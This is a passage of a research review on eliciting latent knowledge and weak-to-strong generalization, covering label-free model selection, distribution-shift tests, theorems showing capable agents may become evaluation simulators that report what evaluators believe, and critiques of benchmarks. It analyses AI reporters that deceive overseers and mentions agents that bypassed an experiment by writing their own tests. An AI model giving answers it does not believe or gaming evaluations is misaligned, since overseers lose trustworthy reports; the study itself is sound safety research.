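The search uses no ground-truth labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues start $\alpha$ at 50 and lower it only if the search is too slow, without looking at validation data. They found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the runs with a file that contained no labels, and one of the researchers replicated the findings on another model with separate code. They do use ground-truth labels to score the students, to train models for comparison, and to choose the best layer and sign for CCS. That choice helps CCS, but it still reached only 67 percent on the mathematics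 task.

Ground truth probably influenced the design of ICM. For instance, the ICM paper reports that starting with no labels gives near-random performance, which can't be measured without the correct answers. But guiding the design this way uses far less label information than picking the best student on every dataset, and it's hard to see how it could account for results this close to the ceiling on several tasks.

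The more serious difficulty for ELK is that labels can be coherent without being true. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing because nothing led the model to settle on that preference. In the vault, a human simulator's answers might also score highly, because a person's beliefs about the diamond are mostly consistent and easy to predict from one another.

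### Choosing and checking without an answer key

If labels aren't available, the experimenter needs some other sign that one student is better than another. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested rules for choosing among checkpoints of language models that they had trained on mathematics problems. One rule chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation questions. Another used the questions without their answers, and chose the checkpoint that most often gave the most common answer among all the checkpoints. The label-free rule did about as well as the one with labels, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. The gains were 0.15 and 0.01 percentage points, with margins of error that included zero.

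That is somewhat reassuring, but these models had trained on correct answers, so they had no weak supervisor whose errors they could learn. In weak-to-strong training, most checkpoints may share the supervisor's errors, and the most common answer would then often be wrong. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) proposes a different signal for image models, the size of the gradient in a model's final layer. It uses held-out labels only to report how good the choice was, so the labels don't influence the choice, but the results are preliminary.

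A compromise is to have people label a few well-chosen items. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) aims to reduce how many labels are needed, but warns that selection can remain unreliable until people have supplied a significant number. For the vault, the informative items would be the plans on which the direct translator and the human simulator disagree, but people can't label any of them correctly.

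Without labels, a failure can also pass unnoticed. In an experiment, a bad method gets a low PGR and the experimenter discards it. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the method doesn't work, researchers may not find out until it fails catastrophically. Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's errors without any labels as an open problem. They suggest some properties that researchers could measure without ground truth: a good student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, give consistent answers, and need little change from the pretrained model. Researchers can easily count disagreements without labels, but fully checking the first property would require ground truth to establish when the supervisor is wrong.

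### Answers that a machine can check

In some domains, correct labels exist for questions that people can't judge. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof.

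People are still far from understanding the argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. He describes his draft guide for human readers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two days after the release, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

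Labels produced by a computer check could make weak-to-strong experiments more realistic. Researchers could train a strong model on people's guesses about which difficult mathematical statements are true, then score its answers against the computer's results. Human ability would no longer limit the difficulty of the test. If the statements were new, the model couldn't have seen the answers in human-written text.

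Such labels may not bring the experiments closer to ELK. The Lean and Mathlib communities list four conditions for accepting the proof: the formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and not some other, and the proof must be valid. Software can check the last three. People have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which was manageable here because experts had already vetted the statement. In the vault example, this step is the hard part, because someone would have to express the question of whether the diamond is on its pedestal in terms of the predictor's variables before a machine could check it, and ELK is about finding that translation.

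We also have less need to ask the model what it knows when a machine can check the answer. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents wrote and ran tests to find out which coding solutions were correct, bypassing both the supervisor and the student. This was cheating in the experiment, but it would be sensible outside it. An experimenter who wants to study elicitation on such tasks has to withhold the checker.

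Machine-checked proofs could still help show what a model knows, which an answer key alone doesn't do. This matters because a wrong answer counts as a failure in ELK only if the model knows it is wrong. If a model has produced a valid proof of a statement, it probably knows that the statement is true. Researchers could train such a model on the answers of people who often misjudge statements of that kind, and then ask it in plain language about the ones it has proved. If the model denied one of them, that would be strong evidence that it had knowingly given a false answer to a question people can't judge. But the questions would all be about mathematics, so the experiment wouldn't cover sensor tampering, such as interference with a camera.

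## Test cases from the same distribution as the training cases

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the training and test cases come from a random split of one dataset. When Burns and colleagues divided each language dataset between supervisor and student, they kept items with the same question or premise on the same side of the split. For chess, they sampled 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor and another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that this design assumes the supervisor's data, the student's data and the test data all come from the same distribution.

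The supervisor therefore makes the same kinds of mistakes, at about the same rate, on the student's training items and on the test items. In ARC's baseline, the training labels contain no mistakes, but the owner later needs answers about plans that people may often misjudge. Burns and colleagues call this change covariate shift, meaning that the cases change but the right way to answer them stays the same. Their main experiments are more about concept shift, in which the training labels follow a somewhat different rule from the one the experimenter wants.

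### What an in-distribution test can detect

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 true-or-false training items and gets 200 wrong. One student always gives the true answer, and another always gives the supervisor's answer. The truthful student matches 80 percent of the labels and the imitator matches 100 percent, so training favours the imitator. Scoring both students against the true answers on 1,000 new items from the same dataset shows which one is the imitator. The supervisor gets about 200 of those wrong too, so the truthful student scores 100 percent and the imitator about 80 percent.

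Now suppose the supervisor labels all 1,000 training items correctly. Both students match every label, so training doesn't favour either. The supervisor also makes no mistakes on new items of the same kind, so both students get a perfect score on the test. They differ only on items that the supervisor gets wrong, and the test contains none. The last two rows of the table add a test on harder items, of which the supervisor gets 40 percent wrong.

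| Training labels | Test items | Student | Training labels matched | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 wrong | Same distribution | Truthful | 80% | 100% |
| 200 of 1,000 wrong | Same distribution | Imitator | 100% | 80% |
| All correct | Same distribution | Truthful | 100% | 100% |
| All correct | Same distribution | Imitator | 100% | 100% |
| All correct | Harder items | Truthful | 100% | 100% |
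| All correct | Harder items | Imitator | 100% | 60% |

When the labels are correct and the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is undefined. The supervisor scores as high as the strong ceiling, and the formula divides by the difference between their scores, which is zero.

A larger test helps if the supervisor's mistakes are rare. With one mistake per 1,000 items, a test of 1,000 items has a 37 percent chance of containing no item on which the two students differ. With 5,000 items, the chance is less than 1 percent. But extra items won't help if the process that generates them never produces a case that people misjudge. In the vault, more episodes with the weak AI in charge would only add episodes that people understand.

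In this respect, training is harder in the weak-to-strong experiment than in the vault, but evaluation is easier. Success in the experiment is still limited evidence about the vault. The supervisor probably makes most of its mistakes on hard items, but it also labels many of them correctly, and the student can learn from the correct labels what a true answer to a hard item looks like. In the vault, the reporter gets no labels for plans that people can't follow.

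### The argument that correct labels are not enough

The worry that Christiano and colleagues raise about the human simulator rests on five premises:

1. The reporter trains only on cases that people label correctly.
2. On those cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.
3. Training compares reporters only by their answers on those cases.
4. On some other cases, people would be wrong even though the predictor represents what really happened, so the two reporters give different answers.
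5. Nothing else about training makes the direct translator more likely than the human simulator.

The first three premises imply that both reporters have the same loss. The fourth implies that it matters which reporter training produces, and the fifth implies that training could produce the wrong one.

Premises 1 and 2 both favor the person training the reporter. Premise 2 assumes that the predictor is right about every case that people are right about. If the predictor misjudges a simple episode, the direct translator reports the misjudgment, contradicts a correct label and has a higher loss than the human simulator. Premise 3 is true of plain fine-tuning but not of methods that also penalize some property of the reporter, such as how it uses the predictor's internal state. Premise 4 is hard to dispute if the system is much more capable than the people who supervise it.

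Most of the disagreement is about premise 5. For any training set, some functions fit every label but give absurd answers on new cases. Neural networks still often generalize well, so training evidently doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit. The existence of a bad function therefore isn't much of an argument by itself.

The human simulator is a more serious rival to the direct translator than an arbitrary bad function is, because predicting what people would conclude from evidence is useful. A model that has learned to predict human writing has had to learn a good deal about how to do this, and a reporter could reuse that ability. The direct translator also reuses something the model already has, its picture of what is happening, but must translate that picture into human terms.

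### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs of the facts in an environment, an agent's decisions and its reward, with arrows showing what influences what. In one example, an agent has to say whether a piece of code is correct. The true answer is $Y$, and a human engineer, the evaluator, makes a best guess $E$. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches $E$ and 0 otherwise.

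An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable. That answer can be false, as when a referee makes an honest but wrong call because he trusts a linesman's mistaken report. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, so rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. However, the reward depends on what the evaluator believes. An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess. It corresponds to the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person.

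Theorem 5.1 concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the agent observes, $o$, its best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth:

$$
\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o)
$$

The theorem is that if the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under every distribution of cases in question. The proof is that when the two guesses differ, matching the evaluator earns more than telling the truth, so a robustly capable agent will give an answer it doesn't believe.

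Whether an agent can learn an evaluator's mistakes depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are. If 200 errors fall at random among 1,000 true-or-false items, the evaluator's most likely answer to each item is still the true one, and honest answers earn the most on average. If instead 180 of the errors fall among 250 items of a kind that the agent can recognize, such as questions about probability, the evaluator gets 72 percent of those items wrong. An agent that knows the truth then earns the most by giving the false answer to all 250 and the true answer to the other 750. It matches 910 labels, while a truthful agent matches 800. But only 750 of its answers are true, compared with 800 of the evaluator's, so a student that learned this strategy in a weak-to-strong experiment would have a negative PGR.

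Theorem 5.2 states that if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The same behaviour is best for both throughout training, so an agent that always pursues the second goal does perfectly in training. In new situations where the evaluator is wrong, the agent competently gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

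The usual weak-to-strong experiment is closer to the conditions of Theorem 5.1, since its labels contain mistakes that a student might learn to predict. ARC's baseline meets the condition of Theorem 5.2 that feedback in training is perfect. The bad outcome is certain for an ideal learner under Theorem 5.1 but only possible under Theorem 5.2, so a study of one situation can be misleading about the other.

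### What the theorems assume

Robust capability is a demanding assumption. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. If the agent learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed, it stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from other measurements or from the usual conditions. A robustly capable agent must make every such adjustment perfectly, and no fine-tuned language model does.

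Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. This assumption is close to premise 5 of the informal argument, but it is partly about what developers know. If experiments gave strong reasons to think that training on correct labels almost always produced the honest agent, developers would no longer be indifferent in practice, though they would still lack the certainty that ARC's worst-case standard requires. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result, which is that correct feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty without some further reason to expect it. Such a reason might come from evidence about how training generalizes, or from methods that use the agent's internal state.

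The theorems also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the true model, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. This leaves out the problem of translating between the predictor's concepts and a person's, which is central to ARC's work. Even if the predictor had a variable called "the diamond is on the pedestal", its reporter could ignore that variable and answer with what a viewer would think.

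Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward. This assumption fits a reporter whose answers are used only to compute a score in training, but fits less well once people use the answers to decide which plans the vault will carry out.

### Errors that are hard to copy

If students were robustly capable in the sense of Theorem 5.1 and could predict their supervisors' mistakes, they wouldn't outperform their supervisors. Students usually did outperform their supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments, which is consistent with the theorem because real students don't meet its assumptions. They train on a limited number of examples, with only one or two passes through the data on reward modelling and language tasks, and they have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller models. Earlier research also found it surprisingly difficult to train one network to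 reproduce another's predictions, even when the network being trained had enough capacity.

The students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often a student and its supervisor gave the same answer on test items. With plain fine-tuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor gets 60 percent of the items right and the student agrees with it on 75 percent. They can agree on correct answers for at most 60 percent of the items, so the student must share the supervisor's mistake on at least 15 percent. The confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own predictions, reduced agreement mainly by reducing copied mistakes. In a handful of settings, the student was right more often than it agreed with the supervisor whose labels it had trained on.

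In Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial labels, students copied predictable mistakes but not random ones, which fits the distinction between learnable mistakes and noise. The team also combined the two kinds by adding random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that was easy to copy. The student filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, so it recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise.

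In the experiment closest to the conditions of Theorem 5.1, the weak label was written into the prompt, and the average PGR fell below 0.05 even with the confidence loss. On several tasks, students trained with that loss still did better than we would expect from the theorem. One explanation is that, with this loss, a student no longer gets the lowest loss just by matching its supervisor.

In another set of experiments, Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were all as accurate as a real supervisor's but had mistakes on different items. They put the mistakes on random items, on the longest or shortest items, on items where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, or on items that model got right most confidently. Results varied enormously, so a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its student will do. When the mistakes fell on the longest items, students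 learned them much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

These results make it risky to assume that a PGR measured with one kind of supervisor will hold for another, especially when going from small models to people, whose mistakes may be easier for a language model to predict. When the labels contain no mistakes, the test must instead measure how far the student's good behaviour extends.

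### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

Easy-to-hard experiments come closer to ARC's baseline, because the training labels are correct and the test cases are harder. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how people do on them. They trained models on puzzles rated below cutoffs ranging from 800 to 1,300 and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. They compared these models with the same models zero-shot, without any training on puzzles.

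Training on easy puzzles improved average performance over the whole test set, even when the rating cutoff for easy puzzles was 800. The gains extended well beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, however, the trained models did no better than the zero-shot ones and sometimes did slightly worse, which would not have been visible in an average over the whole test set.

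This is some evidence that training on easy cases won't bring out everything a model knows. But a model that misses a hard puzzle may not know the best move, and ELK is about what a model knows but doesn't report. The difficulty ratings are also imperfect because they describe how hard people find the whole puzzle, while the model only had to give the first move.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it reliably after training on correct labels. They trained models on the same number of items below various difficulty cutoffs. Including harder items generally improved accuracy, so training only on easy items reduced accuracy even when the labels were correct. Large models trained on easy items still often did well. In a preliminary experiment, the team had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and trained models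 on the easiest 30 or 50 percent. These models generalized very well to the harder questions, though noise in GPT-4's judgments may have put some easy questions among the hard ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that pretrained language models often generalize relatively well from easy to hard data, sometimes doing as well as models trained on hard data. Training on hard data shows how much the same model can do, much as the strong ceiling does. They used seven measures of difficulty, six of them based on people, such as school grade level. They even argue that collecting easy data can be better when the goal is to do well on hard cases, because hard data costs more to label and its labels contain more mistakes.

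Later work found less generalization. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They used a model from educational testing, in which the probability that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ is

$$
P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}
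$$

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88 percent chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, then trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Models generalized best to groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest group helped with other easy groups, but performance fell quickly in the harder half. When the difficulty gap was large, training sometimes made a model perform worse than it had zero-shot. Results also varied by model and dataset. Qwen models generalized moderately well on school mathematics problems, while Llama models mostly didn't, and training made almost no difference on a set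 of school science questions. Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, including the one by Hase and colleagues, may have overestimated generalization from easy to hard data.

The two studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with how hard models found the questions. The highest correlation was 0.56, for the length of the answer to competition mathematics problems. They treat this as a reason to measure difficulty by how hard models find the questions. For ELK, difficulty for people is closer to what matters, because the cases of interest are ones that people can't judge but the model understands. Many questions in Kordi and colleagues' hardest group are ones that most models get wrong. Low accuracy on that group is weak evidence about honesty, because even an honest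 model can't report knowledge it lacks.

The results below zero-shot performance are more relevant to ELK. The model answered more of those hard questions correctly before it was trained on correct answers to easy questions. The training may have hidden knowledge the model still had, or it may have damaged the model's ability to work out the answers. The models had also already been tuned to follow instructions, so further training may have had less to bring out than in the pretrained models that Hase and colleagues studied.

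### When another feature stands out more than truth

A test can also differ from training in ways other than difficulty. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activations of Llama models using only statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 percent of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 67 percent, although another method reached 75 percent on the same model when trained on balanced data.

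The same approach did worse when the new cases contained a distracting feature. In one experiment, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods in the study by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in a solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the character's opinion lowered accuracy more because it stands out more in the model's internal representation.

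They found something similar with statements by politicians and other public figures. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of nearly all methods, including the probe trained on number comparisons, matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Testing on additional number comparisons would not have revealed this, because a statement that one number is larger than another has no political leaning.

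A method that follows the character's opinion is tracking what someone believes, which partly resembles the problem in the vault. But the prompt states the character's opinion, whereas a human simulator has to work out what a person would believe. The study also didn't test weak-to-strong training, so it doesn't show how a fine-tuned student would respond to the same distraction.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

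Some recent weak-to-strong studies do change the distribution, but usually not at the point that matters in the vault. Jeon and colleagues train the supervisor on one kind of data and have it label another. They compare the supervisor to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. In one experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs that had been artificially damaged in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative.

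This shows that the usual finding, that students outperform their supervisors, can depend on the supervisor being familiar with the data it labels. However, the student's test photographs had the same kind of damage as its training photographs. The experiment therefore makes the labels worse but doesn't test whether the student can handle cases outside its training distribution, as the vault's reporter must.

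Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to train several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student begins with items on which all the supervisors agree. By the end of training, it usually gives the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it is never given the correct labels. This works because supervisors trained from different random starting points vary a lot in how well they perform on unfamiliar data. It would help less in the vault, where everyone watches the same footage. If a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, all the viewers will agree that the diamond is safe, and the method would treat the case as easy.

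Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, explain mathematically why a mismatch of this kind can be harmful. In their example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, and a supervisor that has seen few exceptions may rely too much on the background. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the proportion of exceptions in the supervisor's training data, and $\eta_u$ the proportion in the data it labels for the student. If the two proportions are equal, the student always outperforms its supervisor given enough weak labels. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ grows.

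A random split makes the two proportions equal, which favours weak-to-strong training. The usual design therefore probably makes the method look better than it would if people had to label cases unlike those they had learned from. Liu and colleagues' experiments on real image datasets supported the theory. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved its performance.

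The theory covers only the case where both models could represent the right answer perfectly and the student does better because it learns more efficiently from limited data. The vault's owner has a different problem, since more footage of the same kind would never reveal a fake that looks exactly like the diamond.

### A test that separates the two reporters

In the numerical example, an experimenter could run a more direct test by removing the supervisor's 200 mistakes from the training data, training the student on the remaining 800 items, and testing it only on new items that the supervisor gets wrong. Training would no longer favour imitation, and on true-or-false test items a truthful student would score 100 percent and an imitator 0.

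With a small model as the supervisor, though, this test would probably be too easy. The 800 correct labels contain almost no information about how the small model goes wrong. A student could imitate its mistakes on new items only if it already knew how small models tend to err, and today's students have had little reason to learn that. A good score might only show that the student had no realistic way to imitate the supervisor's mistakes.

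People are better supervisors for this purpose because a pretrained model has already learned a lot about their mistakes. An experimenter could train a student on questions where the common belief is correct, then test it on questions where the common belief is false. A human simulator would fit all the training labels but repeat the misconceptions in the test. The experimenter would also need evidence that the student knew the true answers, such as a high score from another copy of the model trained on questions like those in the test.

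Even this test would have a weakness, because people have written corrections of many popular misconceptions and the student may have read them. Researchers can avoid the problem by building the disagreement into the data or the model, as they have with datasets of tampered measurements and "quirky" models trained to make mistakes under particular conditions. The best natural test cases would be questions that people reliably get wrong and the model gets right, and for which nobody has yet published a correction. Such questions are hard to find because the experimenter has to know the right answers but may make the same mistakes as other people.

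## Classification tasks and questions about a predictor's latent state

Questions that people get wrong and the model gets right would make a better test, but the score would still measure only whether the student's answers are correct. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is about whether the answers match what the model knows. A model that knows the answer and reports it will be correct, so an answer that meets one standard usually meets the other. An answer meets only one when the model reports a mistaken belief, or when it reaches a correct answer without reporting what it knows.

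### Correct answers and honest answers

In a classification benchmark, a model has to predict the correct label for a text. Burns and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into true-or-false items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. They also replaced the model's output layer, which normally scores every word or word fragment that could come next, with one that has only two outputs. The student gets an item right if its answer matches the label, regardless of what it represents internally.

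An ELK question is about what a particular predictor represents as happening, and a wrong answer counts as a failure only if the model understands the question and knows the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues list some informal signs that a model knows a fact: the fact matters for the model's original task, some feature of its internal computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model does better at the task because of that feature. A predictor that correctly forecasts the fake screen ripping in the vault shows all of these signs.

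The signs are harder to apply to a language model that answers a science question. The model was originally trained to predict text, and knowing what people write helps it do that. As long as textbooks are right about photosynthesis, a feature that tracks their content improves the predictions as much as one that tracks photosynthesis itself, so a correct answer doesn't show which feature the model used.

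*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on developing and governing AI systems that do not lie, distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A model is honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true. Burns and colleagues use this distinction, and the table applies it to the vault.

| What happened | What the predictor represents | Reporter's answer | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
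| A robber took the diamond | A robber took it | "It is gone" | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took the diamond | It is on its pedestal | "It is on its pedestal" | No | Yes |
| The diamond stayed in place | A robber took it | "It is on its pedestal" | Yes | No |
| A robber took the diamond | A robber took it | "It is on its pedestal" | No | No |

An honest answer is false when the robber has fooled the predictor as well as the people. If the predictor instead mistakes something harmless for a theft, a reporter that says what a viewer would say gives a true but dishonest answer. A benchmark score depends only on the "True?" column.

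Two students can therefore have the same score but differ in whether they report what they know, which is what matters for ELK. Suppose both get 80 percent of the items right. One knows only those answers and reports them all, so it never gives an answer it knows to be wrong. The other knows 95 percent of the answers and misreports some of them.

In some of the datasets, the correct label is a human judgment. Four of the 22 language datasets are about ethics, including one on whether an excuse is valid. Others are about sentiment, and the reward-modelling task is to predict which reply people prefer. A direct translator and a human simulator would give the same answers on these tasks. Experiments on them can still show whether a student copies a small model's mistakes, but not whether it would report a fact that people had missed.

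### What the strong ceiling measures

The strong ceiling, the large model's score after training on ground-truth labels, might distinguish ignorance from misreporting. Burns and colleagues say that it should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". If it did, then whenever the ceiling model got an item right and the student got it wrong, the student would have known the answer but not reported it. That would bring the experiment much closer to ELK.

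But the ceiling can be too high, because training on ground-truth labels can teach the model things it didn't know. For instance, a model might learn from thousands of examples how strict the labellers were about excuses. The ceiling can also be too low, because fine-tuning may not bring out everything the model knows. Suppose again that the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75. If the model knew only 77 percent of the answers before fine-tuning, the student recovered 15 of a possible 17 points, or 88 percent. If it knew 90 percent, the student recovered 15 of 30 points, or half.

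A prompting experiment gives some evidence about how much the ground-truth labels teach. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well as they did after fine-tuning on ground truth. Five examples can't teach a model much science, so most of the ceiling on those tasks probably reflects knowledge the largest models already had. Smaller models did much worse with prompts than with fine-tuning, and it's unclear whether fine-tuning taught them the knowledge or drew out what they already had.

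The reward-modelling results suggest that a ceiling can also be too low. The large model scored higher after ground-truth training when Burns and colleagues had first trained it on the text of the chats, without the preference labels. The original ceiling therefore wasn't the best this model could do with the same labels. The chat text may also have taught the model something, since people or stronger models had written some of the replies.

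Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, question the ceiling for another reason. They argue that a student can learn facts from its supervisor that it didn't already know, so weak labels may add knowledge as well as bring out latent knowledge. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks. The figures are averages over the 180 runs.

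| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the ceiling model is right | 89.2% |

To separate the two sources of improvement, Goel and colleagues looked at items where the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed. The student was right on 71.9 percent of the items that only the ceiling model got right, which they attribute to elicitation, and on 42.2 percent of the items that only the supervisor got right, which they attribute to knowledge from the supervisor.

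The second group is much smaller. The averages imply that the ceiling model alone was right on about 10 percent of the test items, and the supervisor alone on about 3 percent. The student's correct answers in the two groups therefore add roughly 7 points and 1 point to its accuracy, respectively. Even if Goel and colleagues are right about where the knowledge came from, elicitation accounts for far more of the student's success on these items.

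The smaller group could also have other explanations. Two fine-tuning runs on the same model usually produce somewhat different mistakes, so a student could be right where the ceiling model was wrong without having learned anything from the supervisor. Or the ground-truth training may have failed to bring out something the model knew. Training a second ceiling model with a different random seed would help settle this by showing how often it is right where the first is wrong.

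Goel and colleagues propose the 89.2 percent figure as a better estimate of the ceiling, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. On true-or-false items, a coin flip would be right on half of those the ceiling model gets wrong. Counting an item as correct when either the coin or the ceiling model is right would therefore give 93 percent, even though the student could learn nothing from the coin.

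They also found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had overlapped less with the supervisor's before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. This fits the idea that the models have complementary knowledge, though a correlation can't establish that the knowledge passed from one to the other.

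PGR also doesn't compare the student with the same model before training. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model did without any training on puzzles, because the weak labels had hidden or damaged an ability it already had. A student like this can still beat its supervisor, which makes its PGR positive, so it would be useful to report the model's score before training as well.

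### A training method built for two balanced classes

The confidence loss, the best method on the language tasks, relies on their true-or-false format. Its formula is

$$
L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)
$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "true" for item $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues raised the weight $\alpha$ from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

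The loss is equivalent to training the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives an item a 30 percent chance of being true, the student gives it 80 percent, and the threshold is 60 percent, so the student's answer rounds to 1. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student becomes slightly more confident that its supervisor is wrong. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence without reversing its answer.

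The threshold makes half of each batch count as true, which keeps the student from becoming confident that everything is true or that everything is false. But it can do harm when one class is rare. In a batch of 32 vault plans where only one involves tampering and "tampering" is the positive label, the threshold would mark 16 plans as tampering, at least 15 of them wrongly. Even if the supervisor had correctly given those 15 a probability of 0, their target with $\alpha = 0.75$ would be 0.75, so the student would learn to raise false alarms.

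Free-text answers have no obvious equivalent of "half the batch", and Burns and colleagues say the balancing is practical only with few classes. They also tried simpler losses that push each prediction away from 50 percent, but these worked poorly on very unbalanced data or without the balancing step.

Burns and colleagues also tried an alternative that needs no comparison across a batch. It multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to sum to 1. In the example above, the products are $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ for "true" and $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ for "false", so the target for "true" is $0.24/0.38$, or about 0.63. They think this method might extend to longer answers. In early tests on two language tasks, it beat plain fine-tuning but did much worse than the main confidence loss. The large gains from that loss are therefore good evidence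 about balanced yes-or-no tasks, but weaker evidence about reporters that must describe what is happening or detect something rare.

### Removing the convenient features of benchmarks

Canavan and colleagues tested related methods on less convenient data. They point out that benchmarks often contain no feature that stands out more than truth, have about as many true items as false ones, and include only questions the model can answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties.

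Canavan and colleagues tested methods that had access to a pretrained language model, unlabelled examples of the task, and labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing two numbers. Some methods used only the unlabelled examples, including contrast-consistent search (CCS) and a form of prompting in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. Easy-to-hard methods used only the easy examples. The researchers also tried combining the two approaches and using ensembles of 128 or 256 probes. For comparison, they ran prompts and probes that had correct labels for the task.

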